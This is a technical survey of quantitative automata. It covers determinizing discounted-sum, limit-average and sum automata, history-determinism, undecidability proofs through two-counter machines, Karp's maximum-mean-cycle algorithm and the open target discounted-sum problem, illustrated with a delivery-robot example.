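(m/(ε(d − 1)²))ⁿ

states, where m is now the largest difference between two weights. This is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/(d − 1) but exponential in the number n of original states. Boker and Henzinger prove lower bounds for all three dependences. One of their two-state automata, with base 3/2, already forces the number of deterministic states to grow roughly as (1/ε)^0.63.

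An approximation also partly answers the inclusion question. We can build deterministic automata A′ and B′ whose scores are within ε/4 of those of A and B, then compute the largest value of A′ − B′. If it is above ε/2, A scores higher than B on some history, so inclusion fails. Otherwise, A never exceeds B by more than ε. This does not decide inclusion, because the test can miss a violation smaller than ε, however small ε is.

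### Limit averages

The three-state nondeterministic automaton for "idle only finitely often" gives satisfying histories 1 and violating ones 0. A deterministic limit-average automaton cannot score all satisfying histories above all violating ones by a fixed positive margin, so its error on some histories must be at least 1/2 or come arbitrarily close to 1/2. No such automaton has a smaller worst-case error than a one-state automaton that returns 1/2 for every history.

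In *Approximate Determinization of Quantitative Automata*, Boker and Henzinger (2012) prove a general version of this result. For any two distinct weights and any way of measuring the distance between scores, some limit-average automaton has no arbitrarily close deterministic approximations. Rescaling the scores or restricting the weights to 0 and 1 therefore does not help. LimSup automata also lack such approximations within their own class, but they have exact deterministic equivalents in a stronger class, as Büchi automata do. Boker and Henzinger left open whether a stronger class with decidable comparison questions could approximate limit averages.

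Limit-average automata can be made deterministic approximately if only the average error matters. *Non-deterministic weighted automata evaluated over Markov chains* (Michaliszyn and Otop, 2019) shows how to do this when a Markov chain generates the histories. For every limit-average automaton and every ε > 0, one can compute a deterministic automaton whose expected error is at most ε. For example, if the robot delivers or idles with equal probability at each step, it idles infinitely often with probability 1, so an automaton that always returns 0 is almost surely correct for "idle only finitely often".

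For more complicated automata, a deterministic automaton can track the set of states that the original automaton's runs can be in. As the random history unfolds, this set eventually enters a group of sets that it cannot leave, and almost all histories that end in the same group have the same value. The deterministic automaton can emit an approximation of that value at every step. Michaliszyn and Otop show that the exact value can be irrational and that no algorithm can compute it in general, so an approximation is the best possible.

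The guarantee depends on the distribution of histories. An agent that learns to maximise the score changes this distribution, possibly towards the rare histories on which the approximation is wrong. In the robot example, a policy that always delivers should score 1, but the approximation gives it 0.

### Runs that can get stuck

Even with a whole-number base, determinization can fail if the automaton is incomplete, meaning that some state has no transition for some label. A run can then become the best one, however far behind it was, if all the runs ahead of it get stuck. Boker and Henzinger show that for every rational base there is an incomplete automaton with no deterministic equivalent.

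Almagor and Dafni give an example over finite histories in which the base determines whether the automaton can be made deterministic. In the state "flexible", each label a has weight −2. A run can also move to the state "committed" through a transition of weight −3, after which every a has weight 0. Only "flexible" has a transition for the label b.

With d = 3, a run that stays flexible for n steps loses 3 − 3¹⁻ⁿ, which is always less than the 3 lost by committing at once. Removing the option to commit therefore leaves a deterministic automaton with the same scores. With d = 2, the flexible run loses 4 − 2²⁻ⁿ, which exceeds 3 from the third step onwards. Its gap behind the committed run, multiplied by 2ⁿ to undo the discounting, is then 2ⁿ − 4 (4, 12, 28, ...). If b comes next, the committed run is stuck and the flexible run determines the score, so a deterministic automaton would have to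 remember the gap. No finite automaton can do this, because there are infinitely many possible gaps.

Almagor and Dafni prove that an algorithm can decide whether any given automaton with a whole-number base has a deterministic equivalent. It has one exactly when only finitely many differences between runs are recoverable. A difference is recoverable if some continuation makes the trailing run the best one. They compute a number N such that a single recoverable difference above N implies infinitely many. They also bound the length of the shortest history with such a difference, so a finite search is enough. The algorithm uses at most exponential memory, and the problem is PSPACE-hard.

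### Sums without discounting

Without discounting, later steps count as much as earlier ones, so the passage of time alone does not make a lead safe. Suppose the two-ward automaton adds up deliveries over a finite history. After n deliveries to ward a, the run for ward b trails by n, but n + 1 deliveries to ward b put it ahead. Because n can be arbitrarily large, no deterministic automaton computes the larger total, and the 2012 paper by Boker and Henzinger shows that none can stay within a fixed distance of it.

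Other sum automata have deterministic equivalents. Mohri asked in the 1990s whether an algorithm could recognise them, and the question stayed open for decades. Most of the literature takes the minimum over runs rather than the maximum and calls these automata min-plus, or tropical, but reversing the signs of the weights turns one version into the other. *Determinization of Min-Plus Weighted Automata is Decidable* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, 2025) proves that an algorithm can decide whether such an automaton has a deterministic equivalent.

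By a known criterion, an automaton has a deterministic equivalent exactly when some bound B limits all recoverable differences. If an equivalent exists, testing all deterministic automata in turn will find it. The hard part is recognising that none exists. It is not enough to find a large recoverable difference and repeat the part of the history in which it arose, because the repetition may also let other runs catch up. In one small automaton, the shortest continuation that increases the difference from 5 to 6 is six b's followed by an a.

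The proof adds letters that stand for unlimited repetition of a stretch of history, which can itself contain such letters. Every automaton without a deterministic equivalent has a finite witness in this extended alphabet. If searches for a witness and for an equivalent run in parallel, one of them must therefore succeed, but the proof gives no limit on how long this takes.

*A Complexity Bound for Determinisation of Min-Plus Weighted Automata* (Almagor, Arbel and Sheinvald, LICS 2026) gives the first such limit. It computes an upper bound on the recoverable differences of any automaton that has a deterministic equivalent, so a single difference above the bound rules out an equivalent. The running time is primitive recursive, which still allows growth far beyond exponential, while the lower bound from the 2025 paper is only PSPACE-hardness. *Representing One Letter Weighted Automata Over the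 Tropical Semiring* (2026) shows that the problem is coNP-complete when the alphabet has one letter.

These results answer the question for sums over finite histories, but not for limit averages or for discounting with other bases. Equivalence remains undecidable for nondeterministic sum automata in general, but the results identify which of them have deterministic equivalents that can be compared instead.

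### History-determinism

An agent can sometimes use a nondeterministic automaton without converting it. An automaton is history-deterministic if someone who sees only the input so far can choose its transitions without losing any value. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) describes the game that defines this property for accept-or-reject automata. In each round, Adam chooses a label and Eve chooses a transition on that label. In the quantitative version, Eve wins if the value of her run equals the value the automaton assigns to the complete sequence of labels. The automaton is history-deterministic if Eve has a strategy that always wins.

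The automaton for "idle only finitely often" fails this test. If Eve never moves to "committed", Adam delivers forever, and her run scores 0 instead of 1. If she moves, Adam idles once and then delivers forever, and her run again scores 0 instead of 1. The two-ward automaton also fails, because Adam can wait until Eve has chosen a ward and then serve the other one. Almagor and Dafni's automaton with d = 3 passes the corresponding test for finite histories, since Eve can always stay in "flexible".

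History-determinism is enough for computing policies. The agent can choose the automaton's transitions along with its own actions, as in the nondeterministic reward machines of Kazemi and colleagues. No choice of transitions can give it more than the true score of a history, because that score is the supremum over all runs. If the agent follows Eve's strategy, it receives exactly the true score, so the best achievable expected score stays the same. The same reasoning applies to games against an opponent.

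An automaton used only in games needs just good-for-gameness, which means that combining it with any game preserves the game's value. This property is equivalent to history-determinism for ω-regular automata, but *Token Games and History-Deterministic Quantitative-Automata* (2021) notes that history-determinism is stronger for quantitative automata.

For discounted sums over infinite histories, a complete history-deterministic automaton always contains an equivalent deterministic one. Suppose Eve's winning strategy has led her to state q. Her run so far must be at least as good as every alternative for every continuation, since otherwise Adam could choose a continuation on which she loses. Her next transition must therefore preserve the best achievable value from q for all continuations. Whether a transition does this depends only on q, the label and the next state, so Eve needs only one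 such transition for each state and label. After n steps, the value of the resulting run differs from the value of the history by at most a constant times λⁿ, which tends to zero.

The last step fails for limit averages, where the remaining history determines the whole value. For most value functions, *History Determinism vs. Good for Gameness in Quantitative Automata* (2021) lists as an open question whether history-deterministic automata can be more expressive or smaller than deterministic ones. It is also difficult to tell whether an automaton is history-deterministic. One approach uses token games, in which Adam builds one or more runs and Eve has to match the best of them with her own. For parity automata, which cover all ω-regular requirements, the 2021 paper on token games describes as an open conjecture the claim that two runs for Adam are enough for an exact test. The 2025 work presents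 this as the 2-token theorem.

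## Why can no algorithm compare two averaging automata in general?

An algorithm that could compare any two nondeterministic limit-average automata could determine whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do. The difficulty comes from nondeterminism in the automaton that is supposed to score higher. An algorithm can easily find the highest average an automaton ever gives or compare two deterministic automata.

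### Finding the highest average

Nonemptiness is the problem of deciding whether some history scores at least v. A history's score is the value of its best run, so the highest score of any history is the highest average of any infinite path through the automaton. Some path with this average reaches a cycle and repeats it forever. The problem therefore reduces to finding the reachable cycle with the highest average weight, which Richard Karp's 1978 algorithm for the maximum mean cycle does.

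Suppose a robot starts at the depot and its automaton has three states:

| From | Possible moves and their weights |
|---|---|
| Depot | to Ward, 4 |
| Ward | to Depot, 0; to Charger, 1 |
| Charger | to Depot, 2; to Charger, 1 |

Let Fₖ(q) be the highest total weight of any path with exactly k steps from the initial state to q. With n states, Karp's algorithm computes these totals for k = 0 to n, using the totals for k − 1 steps to find those for k. Here n is 3, and a dash means that no such path exists:

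| Steps | Depot | Ward | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | – | 4 | – |
| 2 | 4 | – | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 6 |

The highest cycle average is then

max over q of min over k < n of (Fₙ(q) − Fₖ(q))/(n − k)

where the formula skips the dashes. For the depot, the quotients are (7 − 0)/3 = 7/3 and (7 − 4)/1 = 3, so the minimum is 7/3. The ward gives (8 − 4)/2 = 2 and the charger gives (6 − 5)/1 = 1. The maximum is 7/3, the average of the cycle from depot to ward to charger and back. Some history therefore scores at least 2, but none scores 2.5.

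The formula works because a path with n steps visits n + 1 states, so it repeats a state and contains a cycle. Removing a cycle of length n − k from the best n-step path to q leaves a k-step path to q whose total is at most Fₖ(q). Fₙ(q) − Fₖ(q) is therefore at most the weight of the cycle, so the minimum for q cannot exceed the highest cycle average. For at least one state, the minimum equals that average.

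The same search works if only some histories count, such as those that satisfy a Büchi requirement. In *Quantitative Language Automata*, Henzinger, Kebis and colleagues (2025) run the scoring automaton and the Büchi automaton side by side and apply Karp's algorithm to every reachable strongly connected component that contains an accepting state. The best cycle need not contain an accepting state, because a run can leave the cycle to visit one at longer and longer intervals, which satisfies the requirement without lowering the average.

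### Comparing automata through a product

If automaton B is deterministic, an algorithm can check whether B scores at least as high as automaton A on every word, a property called inclusion. Chatterjee and colleagues run the two side by side as a product automaton whose weights are A's minus B's. Inclusion fails exactly when some run of the product has a positive value. The test takes polynomial time for both limit averages and discounted sums. A may be nondeterministic, because one run of A that scores higher than B's only run on the same word is enough to refute inclusion.

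If B is nondeterministic, the product can report violations that do not exist. Suppose A scores 0.3 on every history and B is the two-ward automaton. On a history with deliveries only to ward b, the product can combine A's run with B's run for ward a, and A's weight then exceeds B's by 0.3 at every step. But B's other run averages 1, so B actually scores higher than A.

The complexity of the four questions depends on both the value function and nondeterminism. In this table, n is the number of states and m the number of transitions, and the time bounds assume that the weights have a bounded number of digits:

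| Automata | Nonemptiness | Universality | Inclusion | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, with any of the three value functions below | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Nondeterministic LimSup | O(n + m) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nondeterministic limit average | O(nm) | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Nondeterministic discounted sum | O(n²m) | open | open | open |

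For discounted sums, the problem is open only in the general case, since automata with whole-number bases can be determinized. For LimSup, an algorithm can compare the Büchi automata for each possible score. This method does not work for limit averages, which have infinitely many possible scores.

Inclusion requires that for every history and every run of A on it, some run of B does at least as well. Universality already has this alternation between "every" and "some", because every history needs some run that reaches the threshold. Nonemptiness requires only one history and one run, so it has no alternation.

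Chatterjee and colleagues describe universality as a game between two players. The first chooses the labels and tries to keep the score below the threshold, while the second chooses the automaton's transitions. The first player cannot see the automaton's state, so the same labels must keep every possible run below the threshold. Their paper *Quantitative Languages* left open whether an algorithm could solve this game for averages.

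### From polynomial equations to counter machines

The answer for sums over finite histories was already known from Daniel Krob's 1994 proof that no algorithm can decide whether two tropical (min-plus) automata are equivalent. Reversing the signs gives the same result for the sum automata here. Krob's proof is algebraic and uses Hilbert's tenth problem, the undecidable problem of determining whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution.

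*What's decidable about weighted automata?* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2022) gives a more direct proof based on two-counter machines. Such a machine is a numbered list of commands that act on two counters, x and y, which start at 0 and never become negative. A command can increase or decrease a counter by 1, jump to another line, jump to one of two lines depending on whether a counter is 0, or halt. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine of this kind halts, or whether it halts with both counters at 0, because any machine can be given extra commands that empty its counters before it halts.

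The proof turns each machine M into a nondeterministic sum automaton whose labels are M's commands. A history is then a claim about what M does, and most histories are false claims. With the signs reversed to fit the supremum convention, the automaton has two properties:

- A history that correctly records M's whole computation, up to a halt with both counters at 0, scores −1.
- Every other finite history scores at least 0.

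M therefore halts with empty counters exactly when some history scores below 0. An algorithm for universality, the question of whether every finite history scores at least 0, would decide whether M halts.

### How the automaton detects false computations

The counters can grow without bound, so the automaton cannot store them in its states and instead uses the total weight of a run as a counter. At the start, it chooses one of five gadgets, parts of the automaton that each check for one kind of error. If a history contains an error, the run through the gadget for that kind of error ends with a total weight of at least 0.

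The command checker follows M's program without tracking the counters. Its total stays at 0 until a halt command appears in the right place, which has weight −1. If a command does not fit the program, the run moves to a "frozen" state where all further weights are 0, so the total stays at 0. The total is also 0 if the history stops before the halt command. If the history continues after the halt, the next label has weight 1 and brings the total back to 0.

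The other gadgets check the conditional jumps. For each counter c, there is one for jumps that require c to be positive and one for jumps that require it to be 0:

| Gadget | Running total | Where the run may freeze | Total after freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-jump checker | −c − 1 | at a jump that requires c > 0 | −c |
| Zero-jump checker | c − 1 | at a jump that requires c = 0 | c − 1 |

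Both gadgets start at −1. In the positive-jump checker, increasing c has weight −1, decreasing it has weight 1, and freezing has weight 1. In the zero-jump checker, these weights are 1, −1 and 0, respectively. A halt command freezes either gadget's total without changing it.

If a history makes a jump that requires c > 0 when c is 0, the positive-jump checker can freeze its total at 0. If the jump is correct, c is at least 1, so freezing leaves a total of at most −1. At a jump that requires c = 0, the zero-jump checker's total can reach 0 or more only if c is positive. This checker also detects a halt with a positive counter, because its total is then c − 1, which is at least 0.

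Consider a machine that increases x once and then counts back down:

1. Increase x.
2. If x = 0, go to 5, otherwise go to 3.
3. Decrease x.
4. Go to 2.
5. Halt.

The correct history gives the following running totals if the gadgets do not freeze before the halt:

| Label | x afterwards | Command checker | Positive-jump checker for x | Zero-jump checker for x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
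| increase x | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| go to 3 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| decrease x | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| go to 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| go to 5 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| halt | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The zero-jump checker reaches 0 after "increase x", but it cannot freeze there because the next jump, to line 3, requires x to be positive. The positive-jump checker can freeze at that jump, with a total of −2 + 1 = −1. The two gadgets for y stay at −1 throughout. The best run therefore scores −1.

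The history "increase x, go to 5, halt" is false because it takes the jump for x = 0 when x is 1. Every command fits the program locally, so the command checker ends at −1. The zero-jump checker has a total of 0 when it reads "go to 5" and can freeze there, so the history scores 0. Another false history follows the correct one up to the second visit to line 2, then takes the jump for positive x to line 3 when x is 0. The positive-jump checker then freezes at −1 + 1 = 0.

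Only a correct halting computation avoids all five gadgets. The automaton must choose a gadget before it reads the history, but this does no harm because a history's value is that of its best run. This is also why the proof needs nondeterminism. A deterministic automaton would have only one total to track two counters and detect every kind of error.

### What the proof implies for sums

Universality is the special case of inclusion in which A has one state and scores 0 on every history, so inclusion is undecidable even when A is this simple. Equivalence is undecidable too, because a nondeterministic automaton can compute the maximum of A and B, and that maximum is equivalent to B exactly when A never exceeds B.

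Almagor and colleagues show that weights of −1, 0 and 1 are enough for these results, and that two labels are enough if one encodes each command as a string of a's followed by a b. Universality becomes decidable, and PSPACE-complete, if all weights have the same sign. Suppose every weight is an integer no greater than 0, and the question is whether every history scores above −v. Once a run's total falls to −v, it can never rise above −v again, so an algorithm only needs to track each state's best total down to −v. With n states, the shortest counterexample has at most (v + 2)ⁿ steps. If weights of both signs occur, a run can make up any loss, which lets the gadgets simulate counters.

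Inclusion remains undecidable even if all weights have the same sign. Adding 1 to every weight of both automata turns weights of −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 1 and 2. This adds the length of the history to both scores, so the higher score stays higher and the difference between the two can still rise and fall.

Equivalence can be easier to decide than inclusion. If A is deterministic and B is nondeterministic, deciding whether they are equivalent is PSPACE-complete, although whether A never exceeds B is undecidable. An algorithm can first check in polynomial time whether B ever exceeds A. If so, the two are not equivalent. Otherwise, no cycle lets a run of B gain on A, so a run that falls too far behind can never catch up. This again leaves only finitely many differences to track.

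### From sums to limit averages

A single loss of 1 does not change the limit average of an infinite history. For the proof to carry over to averages, the loss must recur at a fixed rate, which repeating the computation achieves. Almagor and colleagues add a label "reset" that returns the automaton from its halted or frozen state to the start, where it can choose a new gadget. They use it to show that no algorithm can decide whether the scores of a sum automaton have a lower bound. If M halts, repeating its correct history k times gives a score of −k, so the scores have no lower bound.

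The same construction works for limit averages. If M halts with empty counters after L commands, repeating the correct computation followed by a reset gives an infinite history. Every run on this history loses at least 1 in each block of L + 1 steps, and the best run loses exactly 1, so the history's value is −1/(L + 1). For the machine above, L is 6 and the value is −1/7.

If M does not halt with empty counters, every infinite history must score at least 0. Resetting before the computation is complete could otherwise let a history escape detection, so the construction sends any run that is neither halted nor frozen at a reset to a state where every further label has weight 1, and the history scores 1. If the history has only finitely many resets, the command checker loses at most 1 after the last reset, so its average tends to 0 or more.

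The remaining histories have infinitely many resets. Each block between two resets contains an error, so some gadget can complete it with a total of at least 0, but the total may fall far below 0 partway through. If x rises to a million and returns to 0 before a false jump, the positive-jump checker's total drops below −1,000,000 before it recovers. With a limit inferior, such dips could lower the score if the blocks keep getting longer.

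Choosing the gadget by block length avoids this problem. Call a block long if its length exceeds the square root of the number of steps before it. In long blocks, the run uses the command checker, which never loses more than 1. In the other blocks, it uses the gadget that detects the error, and the dips there are too small to affect the limit average. The first N steps contain at most on the order of √N long blocks, so the losses in them average out to 0. Some run therefore has a limit average of at least 0, and so does the history.

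An algorithm that decides whether every history has a limit average of at least 0 would therefore also decide whether M halts. The reductions used for sums then show that inclusion and equivalence are undecidable too.

The result for limit averages first came from work on games. In 2010 Degorre, Doyen and colleagues proved that mean-payoff games with imperfect information, in which a player cannot see the exact state, are undecidable. In *Mean-Payoff Automaton Expressions*, Chatterjee and colleagues used this to show that universality, inclusion and equivalence are undecidable for nondeterministic limit-average automata. The counter-machine proof for sums came later, and Almagor and colleagues acknowledge in their 2011 version that it uses similar ideas.

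### Strict thresholds and periodic histories

Universality is undecidable when the question is whether every history scores at least v. Henzinger and colleagues list the strict form, whether every history scores more than v, as open. They study "quantitative language automata", which score a whole set of histories, for example by its lowest-scoring history. In their setting, the two forms correspond to asking whether some history scores below v and whether some history scores at most v, respectively.

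| Question about a nondeterministic limit-average automaton | Status |
|---|---|
| Does some history score at least v, or more than v? | polynomial time |
| Does every history score at least v? | undecidable |
| Does every history score more than v? | open |
| What is the greatest lower bound of all scores? | not computable |

The counter-machine construction does not settle the strict form. With a threshold of 0, the answer is "no" whether or not M halts, because a history that repeats a false computation can score exactly 0. With a threshold slightly below 0, the answer depends on how long M runs. A machine that halts after a million commands produces a score of about −0.000001, and one that runs longer before halting produces a score even closer to 0, so no threshold below 0 separates all halting machines from those that never halt. For the same reason, this construction does not rule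 out an algorithm that approximates the greatest lower bound to within a given error.

It is also undecidable whether every eventually periodic history, meaning one that settles into a repeating cycle, scores at least v. This is because the history that shows a machine halts is itself periodic.

The answers to the two questions can also differ. Suppose the robot delivers to one of two wards at every step, and the two-ward automaton scores the better-served ward. On an eventually periodic history, the two delivery rates add up to 1, so the higher rate, which is the score, is at least 1/2. If the robot alternates between the wards in blocks that grow fast enough, the limit inferior of each ward's delivery rate is 0, so the score is 0. Every eventually periodic history therefore passes a threshold of 0.4, but the alternating history fails it.

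With the limit superior, every history in this example scores at least 1/2, because at any time at least one ward has received half or more of the deliveries. More generally, Henzinger and colleagues prove that for nondeterministic automata with the limit superior, the scores of eventually periodic histories come arbitrarily close to the greatest lower bound of all scores, though this can fail with the limit inferior.

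### Comparisons that remain possible

Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every pair of automata, but an algorithm may still answer the question for a particular pair. An algorithm can also compute the exact scores of both automata on any given eventually periodic history by combining each automaton with the repeating history in one graph and applying Karp's algorithm.

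This allows a search for counterexamples to universality that tests eventually periodic histories one by one. With the limit superior, the search finds a counterexample whenever one exists, because some eventually periodic history must then also score below the threshold. With the limit inferior, it can miss failures that occur only on histories that never settle into a cycle. In both cases, the search runs forever if no counterexample exists.

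A stricter test called simulation, which Chatterjee and colleagues introduced for this purpose, can confirm inclusion. In the simulation game, one player chooses the labels and A's transitions, and the other responds with B's transitions. Both players can see the states of both automata. If the second player can always keep B's score at least as high as A's, inclusion holds. For limit averages, deciding whether the second player can do this is in NP ∩ coNP, so both positive and negative answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time.

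Simulation can fail even when inclusion holds. Suppose A and B are two-ward automata, but B chooses which ward to count at the first step and A chooses at the second. The delay does not affect the average, so every history gets the same score from both. In the simulation game, however, the first player can wait for B's choice, choose the other ward for A and then send all deliveries there, so A's run averages 1 and B's averages 0.

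Restricting the automata can also make exact comparison possible. It is enough for B to be deterministic. Mean-payoff automaton expressions also allow comparison, because they build their scores from deterministic parts. So do functional automata, which are nondeterministic but give the same value to all accepting runs on a given history. For example, suppose a finite history scores its number of a's if it ends in a, and its number of b's if it ends in b. A functional sum automaton can guess the last label at the start, count accordingly and accept only if the guess was correct. No deterministic sum automaton can compute this score. After n a's the score is n, and a following b must change it to 1, so that step would need weight 1 − n for every n, but the automaton has only finitely many weights.

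The product test works again for functional automata over finite histories if it considers only accepting runs and the two automata accept the same histories. Any accepting run of B then gives B's true score, so the test cannot report a false violation by pairing A with a poor run of B.

Realizability is undecidable even for functional automata with sums or averages, although it is decidable for deterministic ones. The problem is to decide whether a system can choose its outputs step by step so that the score meets a threshold whatever inputs it receives. *Quantitative Languages Defined by Functional Automata* (2011) proves the undecidability by encoding two-counter machines.

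## Why is the same comparison still open for discounted automata?

Nobody knows whether an algorithm can compare every pair of nondeterministic discounted-sum automata. Algorithms can decide inclusion and equivalence when both automata have the same whole-number base d = 1/λ. For other rational bases, the difficulty is detecting exact ties. If two discounted scores differ, the difference shows up after finitely many steps, but if they are equal, this may never be confirmed. No known algorithm can even decide in general, given a rational λ and a rational target t, whether some infinite sequence of two given weights has a discounted sum of exactly t.

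### When the base is a whole number

With a whole-number base, one can determinize both automata and compare the results, but the deterministic automata can be exponentially large. Bansal and colleagues avoid this by building a Büchi automaton that reads a history and a run of A on it, guesses a run of B on the same history, and uses a comparator to check that B's run scores at least as high. Inclusion holds exactly when the Büchi automaton accepts every pair of a history and a run of A on it.

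The comparator has on the order of μ²/d states, where μ is the largest weight, and checking what a Büchi automaton accepts takes polynomial memory. Inclusion, equivalence and strict inclusion (whether B always scores higher than A) are therefore PSPACE-complete. The earlier determinization-based method gave only an exponential time bound. The result assumes that the input gives the weights and the base in unary, where the number n takes n symbols, because the comparator grows with the value of μ, not its number of digits.

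*Automata-Based Quantitative Reasoning* (Bansal, 2020) compares software tools for both approaches. One tool determinizes the automata and then uses linear programming, while the others use comparators.

### Why exact ties are the obstacle

For other bases, an algorithm can still compare scores approximately. Let V be the largest absolute weight in A or B. After n labels, the best run so far determines each automaton's final score to within Vλⁿ/(1 − λ), so the difference between the two scores is known to within twice that amount. At λ = 0.9 with weights 0 and 1, the error in this difference is at most about 0.0005 after 100 labels.

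Suppose an algorithm examines all prefixes of length 1, then all prefixes of length 2, and so on. It can stop in two situations:

- After some prefix, A leads by more than the margin. Inclusion then fails.
- After every prefix of some length, B leads by more than the margin. Inclusion then holds.

If neither ever happens, B never scores lower than A but ties with it on at least one history, and the algorithm runs forever. Equivalent automata tie on every history, so this method can confirm that two automata differ but never that they are equivalent.

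With a whole-number base, the difference between two runs can take only finitely many values while the comparison is undecided. If the runs tie, a difference must eventually repeat, and an algorithm can detect the loop. With other bases, the differences may never repeat. Bansal gives an approximate inclusion algorithm for bases between 1 and 2, combining a lower and an upper approximation, but it does not settle exact inclusion.

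### The target discounted-sum problem

Jean-François Raskin raised a simpler question about exact values while analysing discounted-sum automata. Given rational numbers λ, t, a and b, with λ between 0 and 1, does some infinite sequence of a's and b's have a discounted sum of exactly t? Boker, Henzinger and Otop named and studied this problem in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, which first appeared in 2015.

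It is enough to consider the weights 0 and 1. Subtracting a from every weight lowers the discounted sum of every infinite sequence by a/(1 − λ), and dividing the weights by b − a divides the sum by b − a. The original problem therefore has a solution exactly when the weights 0 and 1 can produce the target

(t − a/(1 − λ))/(b − a).

Suppose λ = 2/5, so that d = 5/2. The sums of sequences of 0s and 1s lie between 0 and 5/3. A sequence that starts with 0 has a sum of at most 2/3, and one that starts with 1 has a sum of at least 1, so no sequence has the sum 3/4. The target 25/21 has a solution, because 1, 0, 1, 0, … has the sum 1/(1 − 4/25) = 25/21.

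### How the problem fits into universality

Strict universality is the question of whether every history scores more than a given threshold. An algorithm for it would also solve the target problem. The proof uses an automaton with the weights 0 and 1 as labels and two runs on every history. The automaton chooses a run at the first step and cannot switch later. One run subtracts (1 − λ)t from each label. After discounting, these amounts add up to t over an infinite history, so the run's value is x = S − t, where S is the discounted sum of the labels. The other run negates each of these weights, so its value is −x.

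For λ = 2/5 and t = 25/21, the amount to subtract is 5/7, which gives these weights:

| Run | Label 1 | Label 0 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2/7 | −5/7 |
| −x | −2/7 | 5/7 |

The score of a history is the larger of x and −x, which is the distance between S and the target. Every history therefore scores above 0 exactly when no sequence sums to the target. In this example, the history 1, 0, 1, 0, … scores 0, so the answer to the universality question is no. If the target were 3/4, every history would score at least 1/12, because the closest possible sum is 2/3.

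Strict universality is the special case of strict inclusion in which A scores the threshold on every history. If the target problem is undecidable, so are strict universality and strict inclusion. The automaton above doesn't show whether non-strict universality is hard, because a distance is always at least 0. No general algorithm is known for the non-strict questions either. Boker and Henzinger note that an algorithm can find the best strategy in a discounted game where both players see every move, unlike in the universality game described earlier.

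### Writing numbers in a non-integer base

In decimal notation, 3.56 means 3 + 5/10 + 6/10². The same notation works in any base β above 1, even one that is not a whole number. Alfréd Rényi introduced these representations, called β-expansions, in 1957. The digits a₀.a₁a₂… in base d stand for

a₀ + a₁/d + a₂/d² + …

which is the discounted sum of the sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, …. With weights 0 and 1, a target has a solution exactly when one can write it in base d with a single digit before the point and no digits other than 0 and 1. In base 5/2, for example, 25/21 is 1.010101….

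In base 5/2, the digits 0, 1 and 2 are enough to write every number. The target problem is difficult because it allows only 0 and 1. When the base is above 2, this restriction forces each digit. In base 5/2, the gap, meaning the sum that the remaining digits must produce, has to lie between 0 and 5/3. The next digit must be 1 if the gap is at least 1, and 0 if the gap is at most 2/3. Neither digit works if the gap is between these two values. A target therefore has at most one solution, which we can work out digit by digit.

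With the target 1/2, the first digits must be 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the gaps are

1/2, 5/4, 5/8, 25/16, 45/32, 65/64, 5/128, 25/256, 125/512, 625/1024, 3125/2048, 5385/4096, 6445/8192.

The last gap is about 0.787, where neither digit works, so no sequence sums to 1/2. The twelve digits come within 0.00002 of the target, which shows that it can take many digits to find out that a target is impossible.

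A search of this kind can reach a gap where no digit works, return to an earlier gap, or continue forever without repeating a gap. If a gap repeats, the digits can repeat too, so the target has a solution. If the search never ends, the target also has a solution, but no finite number of steps can confirm it. An algorithm can therefore always confirm that a target has no solution, but it may not be able to confirm that a target has one.

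No one knows whether the third outcome ever occurs for a rational target in base 5/2. If it never does, every rational target with a solution has one that eventually repeats, and the problem for this base is decidable.

More generally, number theory offers little help with rational bases that are not whole numbers. A greedy expansion uses the largest possible digit at each position. In a whole-number base, the greedy expansion of every rational number eventually repeats. A theorem by Klaus Schmidt implies that in any rational base that is not a whole number, some rational number has a greedy expansion that never repeats. *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* quotes the mathematician Nikita Sidorov on writing 2/5 in base 3/2: "virtually nothing is known about this expansion".

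Some digit patterns cannot represent a rational number. Consider a representation in base 5/2 with 1s only at positions 3, 9, 27 and later powers of three. If the number were rational, each digit would at most double the denominator of the gap, so a positive gap at position n would be at least a constant times 1/2ⁿ. Each 0 then multiplies the gap by 5/2, so the next 1 must come before position 2n plus a constant. The distance between successive powers of three eventually exceeds this limit, so the number cannot be rational. This argument excludes patterns with very long blocks of 0s, but not every non-repeating pattern.

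### Cantor sets and repeated maps

The same problem appears in geometry. One builds the Cantor set by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The sums in base 5/2 arise in a similar way. The first digit excludes every target between 2/3 and 1, the middle fifth of the range from 0 to 5/3. Each later digit excludes the middle fifth of every remaining interval.

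After division by 5/3, the possible sums therefore form the "middle-fifth" Cantor set. The target 1/2 corresponds to 3/10, so 3/10 is not in this set. Testing whether a rational number is in the ordinary Cantor set is easy because its base-3 expansion repeats. An algorithm for the target problem would provide a test for the middle-fifth set.

The target problem is also related to piecewise affine maps, which divide the number line into intervals and apply a formula of the form ax + b on each one. The digit-by-digit search applies such a map repeatedly, because it multiplies small gaps by d and subtracts 1 from larger ones before multiplying. Even in one dimension, it is not known whether an algorithm can always decide if repeatedly applying a given piecewise affine map takes one given number to another. If the target problem is undecidable, this problem is undecidable too.

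### Discount factors of at least 1/2

With two weights and λ at least 1/2, the problem is simple because every target between the smallest and largest possible sums has a solution. For weights 0 and 1, one can choose 1 whenever the gap is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. A gap below 1 grows to less than 1/λ, which is at most 1/(1 − λ), the largest sum the remaining weights can produce.

With more weights, every target between the extremes has a solution exactly when each gap between neighbouring weights is at most λ/(1 − λ) times the gap between the smallest and largest weights. For λ = 2/5, this factor is 2/3. The weights 0, 1 and 2 meet the condition because 1 is less than 4/3, but the weights 0 and 1 fail it because 1 is greater than 2/3.

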